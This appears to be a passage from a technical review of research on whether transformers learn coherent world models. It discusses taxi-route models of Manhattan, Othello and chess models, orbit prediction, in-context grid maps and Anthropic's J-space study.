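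They trained separate models on three kinds of route. The first was the shortest path between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second was the shortest path after random changes to the length of each street, to imitate traffic. The third was a random walk, in which the move at each junction is chosen at random from the legal ones rather than to reach a destination.

All three models passed the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal move almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of origins and destinations, they produced valid routes in 96% to 99% of cases, and the first model found the shortest path in 97%. A linear probe could read the current junction from their activations with 91% to 99% accuracy, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

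### Two tests on a grid of four junctions

Vafa and colleagues doubted that these results showed much about the map. They treated the city as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every state and legal move. In the taxi data, each state combines a junction with a destination, so there are about 21 million states.

In a simpler example, a taxi with no destination drives between four junctions. The junctions form a square with streets on every side except the west.

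| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A (north-west) | east to B |
| B (north-east) | west to A, south to D |
| C (south-west) | east to D |
| D (south-east) | west to C, north to B |

Let L(q) be the set of all sequences of moves that are legal from state q, and M(s) the set of all sequences that the model accepts after a route s. A model accepts a sequence if it gives every move in it a probability above some threshold, usually 1%. The model has recovered the world if

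M(s) = L(q) for every state q and every route s that leads to q

Vafa and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the model accepts all the legal next moves, and no others, after every route. Checking one move at a time isn't enough in practice, because a model can be almost perfect on single moves while encoding nothing about the state of the world. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and any column that isn't full is a legal choice. A model that always assigns each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board, yet its chosen move is legal in more than 99% of states.

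Junctions A and C show the same problem on the grid. East is the only legal move from either, so a model that confuses them will pass any test of the next move. They differ only on the second move, because "east, south" is legal from A and "east, north" is legal from C. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two distinct states, some sequence is legal from one but not the other, provided the automaton has no redundant states. The two new tests look for such sequences.

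The sequence compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state. For example, the routes "east, south" and "east, west, east, south" both lead from A to D. Suppose the model accepts "west, east, north" after the first route, but after the second it gives the final "north" a probability of 0.2%. The pair fails, even if the model's top prediction is legal at every step. The compression score is the share of pairs that pass.

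Sequence distinction tests whether the model correctly separates routes that lead to two different states. From A, the route "east, west" ends at A and "east, south, west" ends at C. Of the continuations of up to two moves, only "east, south" is legal at A but not at C. Suppose the model accepts "east, south" and "east, west" after the first route but neither of them after the second. Its recall is 1 because it separates the routes on "east, south", the only real difference. Its precision is 1/2 because it also separates them on "east, west", which is legal from both junctions. A model that accepted the same continuations after both routes would have a recall of 0.

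### The scores

The Manhattan map allows far too many continuations to check them all, so for the compression test Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked every move in them after the other route.

| Model trained on | Top move legal | Junction read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
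| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails on half of the compression pairs. Its compression score is 100% when continuations are one move long, so it fails only on longer ones.

Compression is a strict test because a single move that falls below the threshold, in any of 30 continuations of 40 moves each, fails the pair. If such failures occurred independently, a rate of about one in 1,700 moves would fail half of all pairs. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.0001% raises the random-walk model's compression to 0.99, but its distinction recall falls to 0.11 because it now accepts many illegal moves. No threshold tested gave a high score on all three measures.

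The scores for the two shortest-path models are harder to interpret. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to legal moves that lead away from the destination, so it would reject many legal continuations. Its distinction recall would be low even if it had a complete map.

### Detours and an impossible map

The detour test avoids that objection because the model only has to get the taxi to its destination by some legal route. As each model generated a route, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached.

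| Model trained on | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The table gives the share of routes that stayed valid. Both shortest-path models fail after very few detours. The random-walk model handles most of them, but its score at 75% drops to 51% if the replacement is always the legal move it ranked least likely.

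The researchers also rebuilt a map from 6,400 generated routes to show what kind of map would fit a model's output. The algorithm starts with the real junctions and uses real streets wherever it can. When a model makes an illegal move, the algorithm adds a new street that makes as much of the remaining route as possible valid. In the map for the random-walk model, some streets run in a different direction from their label, and some would need bridges to pass over other streets.

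A few mistakes in the generated routes could make the reconstructed map look wrong even if the model had learned the streets correctly. To check this, the researchers took correct routes and relabelled random moves at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes resembled Manhattan much more closely than the model's map did. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

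Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello-GPT, and the version trained on random legal games did well, with a compression score of 0.98. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00, and in the detour test only 66% of its games were valid when random moves replaced 1% of its own. On puzzles about three people in three seats, GPT-4 solved every fully specified case, but its compression score was only 0.21. For this score, the researchers asked each chatbot whether a further statement was consistent with the earlier ones, so they measured the consistency of the chatbot's judgments rather than of its predictions. All of the chatbots date from 2024 or earlier.

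MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, reported that a model could give near-perfect directions without having formed an accurate internal map. That claim is about the model's internals, but compression, distinction, detours and the rebuilt map all test its outputs.

### Opening the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues used probes and edits, not attribution graphs, to examine the activations of the 48-layer random-walk model. Their results therefore don't depend on a transcoder, but they include no complete trace of how the model made any one prediction.

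The researchers averaged the model's activations over many visits to each junction and used these averages to compute a difference-in-means direction for each one. The taxi's position could be decoded at layer 18, where comparing the activations with the averages identified its junction 99.7% of the time on new rides.

To test whether the model uses it, they picked two junctions, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but need different moves to get there. While the taxi was at X, they changed the activations at layer 11 to

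h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_T and u_X are the directions for the two junctions. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from T. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they used the directions of random junctions.

They tested for streets in two ways. In the first, they inserted the direction for a junction into an otherwise averaged state, gave the model a move, and looked for the junction whose direction grew most. On the small grid, inserting B's direction and giving "south" should strengthen D's direction. The correct junction ranked first among more than 4,500 candidates for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

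In the second test, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict which junction a move would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2% of moves from junctions outside their training set. Manhattan's regular blocks may have made this easier. The junction directions also encode latitude and longitude (R² = 0.988), so a probe for north that only shifted the coordinates one block north would often predict the right junction. The first test is better evidence because in it the model carries out the transition itself.

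To choose a route, the model needs the direction of the destination as well as a map of the streets. It represents that direction as an angle in a plane of its activations, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They could read the direction with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set the compass to a particular direction, the taxi headed that way. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

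The model also keeps a running estimate of its position instead of recomputing it from all the moves. Erasing the position information from earlier steps of rides with 27 to 34 moves reduced the accuracy of decoding the current junction from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping that information for just the last six steps restored accuracy to 91.7%.

### How a good map can produce illegal moves

Suppose the taxi on the small grid is at C, but the model's direction for A is the most active. The model moves the taxi east, which is legal from both A and C. The taxi is now at D, but the model's activations represent B, where south is legal. The model then moves the taxi south, off the road. The model's map has no mistakes, but the reconstruction algorithm would have to add a street south from D.

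Randomly relabelling moves, which controls for copying mistakes, would not reproduce this kind of error. A better control would be a driver who has the correct map but is occasionally mistaken about their position on it.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the model misplaces the taxi in this way because it stores junctions in superposition. Most of the variation among more than 4,500 junction directions lies in 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. The average angle between a junction's direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48 degrees.

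A rough calculation shows that the model is more likely to confuse neighbouring junctions when its position signal is weak. If the model writes the true junction with strength s, the nearest neighbour also receives s × cos 48°, or about 0.67s, which leaves a margin of 0.33s. At the end of the test routes, a typical signal of 430 gives a margin of about 142. The noise there is about 50, so a mix-up is unlikely. In one group of rides that ended in an illegal move, the median signal was 244, which gives a margin of only about 80, so a moderate fluctuation can make the wrong junction the most active.

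The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides are like this, because the origin and destination in the random walks are typically 9 moves apart. In the test used to rebuild the map, they are typically 32 moves apart. Positions like this made up 5.4% of that test but accounted for 57% of the rides that left the road.

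The wrong junction is not always the most active one when the taxi leaves the road.

- In 25% of cases, a wrong junction that overlaps with the true one becomes the most active.
- In 24%, the true junction is still the most active, but others that are active alongside it promote an illegal move.
- In 29%, the signal is so weak that an unrelated junction takes over.
- In 16%, the model is also close to giving up on reaching the destination, and the position code is unusually noisy.

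Removing the noise from the position code cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the group. The researchers could also produce illegal moves in healthy states by weakening the signal and adding noise. These results are strong evidence that interference causes the errors.

Most mix-ups are harmless. The model tends to give similar directions to junctions with the same legal moves, which Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the junctions into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of junctions had a direction closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. On the small grid, the directions for A and C would be close together, so confusing the two would still give a legal next move. The model can then use earlier positions to correct the mistake before it matters. In this model, about two thirds of mix-ups disappeared within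 five moves.

The same account explains much of the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. The activations at the end of both routes always represented the correct junction, even in the 94 pairs that failed. The disagreements arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to 4 moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away.

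Finally, they added the direction for the true junction after every move, which strengthened the position signal throughout each ride.

| Test | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rides that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

All three scores improved, so the rest of the model can use a clear position well when it is given one. But the researchers had to supply the true position at each step, so the edit doesn't repair the model. Even then, the model failed almost a third of the compression pairs and more than a quarter of the detour rides. Some failures may come from parts of the model that the edit doesn't affect.

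### What survives on each side

The results of Vafa and colleagues remain accurate as a description of behaviour. The random-walk model does not behave coherently on long routes. If it directs a taxi off the road, the effect on the passenger is the same whether the model has a bad map or has lost track of its position.

Their conclusion about the map does not hold for this model. A map rebuilt from the model's routes combines errors in the model's own map with errors in locating the taxi, and here most of the errors seem to come from locating the taxi. This matters for repairing the model or extracting what it has learned, because most of Manhattan's streets can be recovered from its activations but not from the routes it writes.

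Beckmann and colleagues call the internal map "highly faithful", which is well supported for junctions but generous for streets, since their two tests missed 23% and 11% of the streets. In a smaller model that they followed through training, the first test's top-five score fell from 59% to 32% during the later part of training, even though the probe's score kept rising. They suspect that the averaged states become less natural for the model as it learns to rely on several past positions, and they treat success on this test as sufficient but not necessary evidence. That may be right, but it makes the claim about streets hard to refute, because a low score does not count against it.

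### Why the training routes matter

Beckmann and colleagues also examined the two shortest-path models, whose maps turned out to be poor on the inside as well.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Junctions where the position edit usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets recovered by the probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
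| Median error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

Both groups conclude that these models have learned usable information about direction but only fragments of a map, which is consistent with how their performance collapses after a few detours.

The first row seems to contradict the original probe, which read the current junction from the same shortest-path model with 91% accuracy, but the two studies read the activations differently. In a separate comparison, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe identified the junction 92% of the time and the averaged directions 54% of the time. But edits along the probe's directions succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 36% for the averaged directions. A trained probe can find the information, but the model seems to make little use of it in that form.

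The amount of training is unlikely to explain the gap. The noisy shortest-path model is the same size as the random-walk model and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. A more plausible reason is that predicting random walks requires more knowledge of each junction. On a shortest path, knowing the general direction and some common turns is usually enough to predict the next move. On a random walk, every legal exit is a likely next move, so the model has to know every exit from the current junction. Similarly, the Othello model trained on random games did far better than the one trained on expert play.

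### The order in which abilities appear

A smaller random-walk model, with 48 layers but a much narrower residual stream, allowed Beckmann and colleagues to measure the same abilities during training.

| Training step | Junctions with all legal moves correct | Compass error | Junctions decoded at least 90% of the time | Streets recovered by the probe | Rides that stay on real streets | Success with detours |
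|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 33° | 4% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 87% | 25° | 9% | 21% | 3% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19° | 71% | 59% | 49% | 29% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19° | 98% | 75% | 87% | 60% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18° | 100% | 83% | 95% | 77% |

The model learns legal moves and the compass before it learns to represent positions reliably. It apparently starts by grouping junctions that have the same exits, then learns to tell the junctions within each group apart. If so, affordance packing is left over from this early stage and remains useful because it limits the effect of confusing two junctions.

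At step 1,500 the model seems to represent the legal moves for 87% of junctions, yet only 3% of its rides stay on real streets. The gap probably arises partly because the first measure uses activations averaged over many visits to a junction. Averaging removes noise that is present on every ride, so this column may overstate the model's ability.

The same run shows a weakness in the compression score. The score was 0.40 at step 200, close to its final value of 0.48, although fewer than 2% of rides stayed on real streets. The model can predict the same wrong continuations for two routes, so a high score means little unless the model also navigates well.

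### Training a model to predict its own next state

A transformer can look back at the entire route whenever it makes a prediction, so nothing forces it to keep a compact record of where the taxi is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second training task to encourage such a record. Let hₜ be the output of the last layer after t tokens, and xₜ₊₁ the next token. A small additional network learns to compute

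ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

and training penalises both the distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and the real hₜ₊₁ and any difference between the predictions that they lead to. On the small grid, the state for D and the move "west" should be enough to work out the state for C, without another look at the route. The additional network is needed only during training.

If the model predicts both the next token and its own next state perfectly, then hₜ is provably a belief state, which means it contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The proof works because the model can get the next token from hₜ, then hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and that token, and so on to the end of the text. However, a state that recorded the entire route would also be a belief state, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two routes to D lead to the same state. Any compactness has to come from training and the limited size of the state.

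In practice, the states became more compact. On random walks, Teoh and colleagues measured an effective dimension of 53, compared with 160 for ordinary next-token training. The compression score rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid routes with 75% random detours rose from 85% to 95%. These scores are not comparable with the original ones because Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, and tested only destinations up to 50 moves away instead of 100.

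Beckmann and colleagues tested the same two models on the original benchmark and found smaller gains in behaviour. Compression was 0.56 versus 0.52, and success with detours (here, the least likely legal moves) was 78.5% versus 77.5%. The internal differences were larger. The probe recovered 94.8% of streets versus 81.9%, and a wrong junction was most active in 0.24% of steps versus 0.56%. We would expect this from a task that rewards predicting the next state, since the streets determine which junction follows a move.

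The evidence on simpler changes to the training task is mixed. Zhong and colleagues report that training a model to predict several tokens ahead improved its compression on the taxi routes, and that an additional objective for its internal states improved it further. Teoh and colleagues found that predicting several tokens ahead left compression almost unchanged at 0.64, but improved the detour score as much as next-latent prediction did. A model can therefore improve on one of these tests without improving on another. So far, the choice of routes has affected the map much more than any of these objectives.

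## Testing the representation on new tasks and adversarial inputs

The taxi models' only task was to predict the next move of a journey. Someone might use such a model for another task, such as estimating distances, or give it inputs unlike any in its training data. A representation that works well for the original task can fail in either case, because training only rewards distinctions that improve predictions on the training data.

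Suppose a counter is on a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, but it can't leave the line. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves, so a model can predict the next move at 3 without distinguishing 3 from 2. The model needs the exact position only to work out when the counter will reach an end. If someone later trains the model to classify the position as odd or even, the layers near the output may not contain the answer, or they may contain it in a form that the new training doesn't use.

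### Learning from a few new examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by giving a trained model small new tasks and looking at how it generalises. They call the test an inductive-bias probe, after the tendency of any learning system to extrapolate from limited data in some ways rather than others. Unlike the probes in earlier sections, it does not read activations. On the line, it works as follows:

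1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model to predict the label from the list of moves, using 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

The counter starts at 1, so the lists "right" and "right, right, left" both end at 2. If the model extrapolates from the position, it should give them the same label every time. It should often give different labels to lists that end at different positions. The two scores are

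R = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where φ(x) is the true state after the moves x, and m(x) is the fine-tuned model's prediction. R measures whether the model respects the state and D whether it distinguishes states. Both are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always answers 0 does perfectly on R but fails on D.

| Transformer | R | D |
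|---|---|---|
| Line, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line, pretrained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello, not pretrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello, pretrained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The pretrained transformer almost always predicts legal moves in Othello, but by these scores the pretraining did not help it generalise from the board. The model tends to treat different boards alike if they allow the same next moves, much as the Manhattan model gives similar directions to junctions with the same exits. D is 0.46 for such boards and 0.63 for boards that allow different moves.

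### Orbits without a law of gravity

In the best-known experiment from the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model read the positions of the planets at regular intervals and predicted the next ones, with an R² above 0.9999. The simulations followed Newton's laws, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

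F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations, but it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of test systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none was Newton's law. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

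A formula search always returns a formula, so five different results suggest that the model's predictions follow no simple law, rather than that the model contains five laws of gravity.

A model may not need forces to predict orbits, since Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A planet's orbit also reveals almost nothing about its mass, which the model needs to calculate the force, because the mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, F/m₂ = Gm₁/r². But this can't explain all the failures. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. In the test on simulated systems, they revealed two force values from each test system, enough to work out the constant factor.

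Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received the positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. These tokens start with random vectors, so the model has to learn which intervals are close together. In the published model, a linear probe recovers the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the typical error is about 11 units. The model predicts orbits far more precisely than that, so it must get finer information about position in some other way, but that information may be hard to reuse.

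Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to make the models more stable. The type of model they got then depended on how much of the orbit it could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve. With a short one, it developed representations of Newtonian force. Newton's law makes the short history sufficient, because over a small time step Δt,

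r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r(t) is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The next position depends only on the last two.

This reply shows that the original failure was not a general limit of transformers. But restricting the history is a strong hint, and the researchers chose it because they already knew the law was local. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a model would find an unknown law without such help.

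### Whether fine-tuning tests the original representation

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a poor result may come from the new training rather than from what the model had learned before. Vafa and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to know what a model will learn next. A low score is much stronger evidence that a representation doesn't guide learning from a few examples than that the representation is missing.

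The scores also depend on the number of examples, so the test doesn't measure a fixed property of the model. For the pretrained Othello transformer, R falls from 0.86 with 10 examples to 0.58 with 500, which means the model becomes less consistent about identical boards. D rises from 0.36 to 0.85 over the same range.

Other results in the study suggest that pretraining did teach the transformer something reusable about Othello boards. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, its accuracy was 96%, compared with 75% without pretraining. They report that inductive-bias scores correlate with performance on three such tasks, but give the correlations without signs. The recurrent network has the best score of the five pretrained networks on the ratio they define for this comparison, R / (1 − D), yet it has the lowest accuracy on all three tasks.

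A small test on commercial models shows that a model can seem to lack knowledge that it has but didn't use. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor, although the models had certainly read about Newton's law. The prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces.

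Studies of other tasks differ on how much a good internal representation helps. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta and Leslie (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes, some with an additional objective of predicting the cube's state. The additional objective made the state easier to read and edit in the activations, and the models with better representations gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder cubes. By contrast, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned on random walks in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. On puzzles larger than those in training, probes could still identify the valid actions, but the models never reached the goal.

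### Chess opponents that look for illegal moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) keeps the task the same and changes the input. It defines a chess model as sound if the model chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that search for one.

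They trained 24 transformers on six collections of games with four training objectives. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. In the adversarial games, an opponent took over as white after 10 moves copied from a training game. It always played legal moves, and it won if the model made an illegal one. The researchers compared five ways of choosing white's move:

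- **Look-ahead:** the move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.
- **Board probe:** the move after which a linear probe makes the largest error about the board.
- **Detour:** the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in one of the Manhattan tests.
- **Random:** any legal move.
- **Model's choice:** the legal move that the model considers most likely.

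The table shows how often two models, both trained on ordinary next-token prediction, made an illegal move. The last column uses 60 random legal moves in place of the copied opening.

| Opponent | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 97% | about 38% | 86% |
| Board probe | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| Detour | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
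| Random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Model's choice | 17% | 29% | 35% |

The look-ahead opponent succeeds too often for rare, random mistakes to explain it. If each of a model's replies had an independent 0.25% chance of being illegal, only about 16% of games with 70 replies would contain an illegal move.

The model trained on human games seems much more reliable until a game starts with an unfamiliar opening. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it has learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones, which concentrates its predictions on a few moves and leads the game back to familiar positions. If so, its low error rate on ordinary games is partly due to the familiar positions in those games.

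These attacks prove that the models are unsound, but they don't show why. A model may have learned the wrong rule for bishops, or it may have learned the right rule but failed to track a bishop's position, just as the Manhattan model failed to track its taxi's. The look-ahead opponent also has access to the model's probabilities, so its success rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary player would see an illegal move.

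Many of the models also broke down once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these models don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of length. A simpler possible explanation is that a GPT-2-style transformer learns a separate vector for each place in the text, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game get no training, so even a model with a good board representation could fail there.

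### What the attacks reveal about board probes

For both chess models in the table, misleading the board probe was less effective at causing illegal moves than playing at random after a familiar opening. Misleading the probe should work well if a model chooses its moves from the board that the probe reads. Training a model and a board probe together also had almost no effect on soundness.

Balogh and Jelasity give two more reasons to doubt that the models depend on the probed board. They calculated which changes to the last layer's activations would improve the next-token prediction and which would improve the probe's prediction, and found that the two directions were almost perpendicular. They also checked the illegal moves that the board-probe opponent had provoked. In the models trained on the largest collections, only 2% to 19% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the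 probe read. The probe was usually right about the relevant squares when the model made its mistake.

They conclude that the board states have no causal role in most of the models. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because their probes read only the last layer. A model could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move and still carry a copy of it to the last layer, where changing it would have little effect. Karvonen's edits to the internal board of another chess network changed its moves, so similar edits in the middle layers would be a better test.

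A probe may also miss information that the model is using. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, researchers could steer the output with a vector even though three decoding methods had failed to read the answer from it.

### Maps that a model builds from the prompt

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, study maps that a model has to build from its prompt, without any new training. They assign unrelated words to the squares of a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid, or to points on a line. For a grid, the prompt is a random walk that lists the word at each step. Earlier work by Park and colleagues had found that a model's activations gradually come to resemble the grid. One way to measure this is

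E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over all pairs. E falls as neighbouring words become more similar.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded but does not affect the model's response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. When the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word. When the same walk was in the user's message, the models struggled to continue it in a new reply, although their activations reflected the grid equally well and only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

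In a harder task, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of an unstated rule, such as "go two squares down", which the model had to apply to a new word. Accuracy was generally low, only about 40% even on the 4 × 4 grid. Simple guessing would come close to that. For the two-step rule, the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, so picking at random from the remaining three would be right a third of the time. For one-step rules, guessing a neighbour from the walk gives similar accuracy.

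The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The models were typically much more accurate when given the coordinates of every word, and some exceeded 75% on the 4 × 4 grid, so learning the rule was not the only difficulty. Neither longer walks nor solved examples of the whole task helped. The activations also reflected the grid less clearly in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the map did not carry over to the part of the prompt where the task required it.

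The pattern may not be a map of the grid. Neighbouring words on the grid often occur next to each other in the walk, so if each word's activations retain traces of the words just before it, neighbours will have similar activations even if the model doesn't represent the grid. This would also explain why the pattern weakens outside the walk. One test would be to move a single word's activations to another part of the grid and check whether the model then predicts the new position's neighbours.

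Lepori and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some did much better than the smaller models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly with explicit coordinates, and usually recognised that a walk came from a grid. Removing their written reasoning made Pro worse but sometimes made Flash better, so it is unclear how much the reasoning helped. These models date from 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

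### Whether one fact has one representation

In these experiments, a model uses information in one setting but not in another, perhaps because it stores the same fact in several forms, each for a different purpose. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* gives a second-hand account of an Anthropic experiment with a similar result. The model reportedly used different mechanisms for the correct statement "bananas are yellow" and the incorrect statement "bananas are red", instead of checking both against a single picture of the world.

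This resembles the experiment by Kamath and colleagues described earlier, in which some of Haiku's attention heads responded when a colour matched "banana" and others when it clashed. But both groups of heads could be reading the same representation of a banana's colour. To test this, a researcher could edit the model so that it completes "Bananas are" with "red", then ask it whether the statement "bananas are red" is true. If it still answers "no", its completion and its answer depend on different information.

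A larger Anthropic study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offers evidence that models do treat some representations differently. The researchers looked for activity that makes a model more likely to say a word at some point, even if not immediately. For each layer l, they averaged the effect of small changes over 1,000 prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

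where hₗ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Combining Jₗ with the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call the activity that a small number of these directions can describe, typically up to 25, the J-space. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

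Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The "Soccer" direction was strongly active before the model answered, and when they swapped it with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". In a broader test, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it, then made swaps of equal size with each. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the part inside the J-space, and in 5% when they swapped the part outside it. When they also stopped the outside part from changing the J-space in later layers, the effect of swapping it fell to zero.

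In another experiment, closer to the question about bananas, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked it to predict the next word, it correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-space. When they asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared there while the model was reading the same passage. So the model can use a property to choose a word without representing that property in the form it uses to name it. The researchers also report that when they suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

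Some of these results follow partly from the method. The researchers chose the J-space directions for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect changes along other directions to have less effect on what it says. They acknowledge that a link with verbal report is built in. The results on reasoning are more informative because the researchers didn't choose the directions for their effect on reasoning. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers say it captures the underlying structure only approximately, so information outside the J-space may still be available for reasoning.

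According to Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, public reactions to the study were polarised and often concerned a claim about consciousness that it does not make. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) examined the comparison with the brain more closely, and Anthropic revised the study partly in response to their queries. In the theory behind the comparison, specialised processors compete to place information in a shared workspace, which broadcasts it back to them through recurrent connections. Anthropic concedes that a transformer has no obviously separate processors, and that the broadcast described in the study happens within a single pass through the layers. The study is therefore better evidence that many parts of the model can use certain representations than that the model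 is organised like a brain.

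## Telling a simulator from a collection of shortcuts

An explicit simulator needs both a state that many parts of the model can read and a transition rule that it can run forward. Engineers have built systems with separate parts for these two jobs, so researchers have concrete examples to compare a language model with.

### A simulator with separate parts

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built game-playing agents from three networks:

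- The vision network compresses each video frame into a short vector z, with 32 numbers for a car-racing game and 64 for a shooting game.
- The memory network keeps a running state h. Given h, the current z and an action a, it predicts a probability distribution for the next z.
- The controller chooses the action from z and h with a single linear formula, a = W[z h] + b.

They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the vision and memory networks on the recordings. They found the controller's weights with an evolution strategy, which tries many controllers and generates new ones from those that score best.

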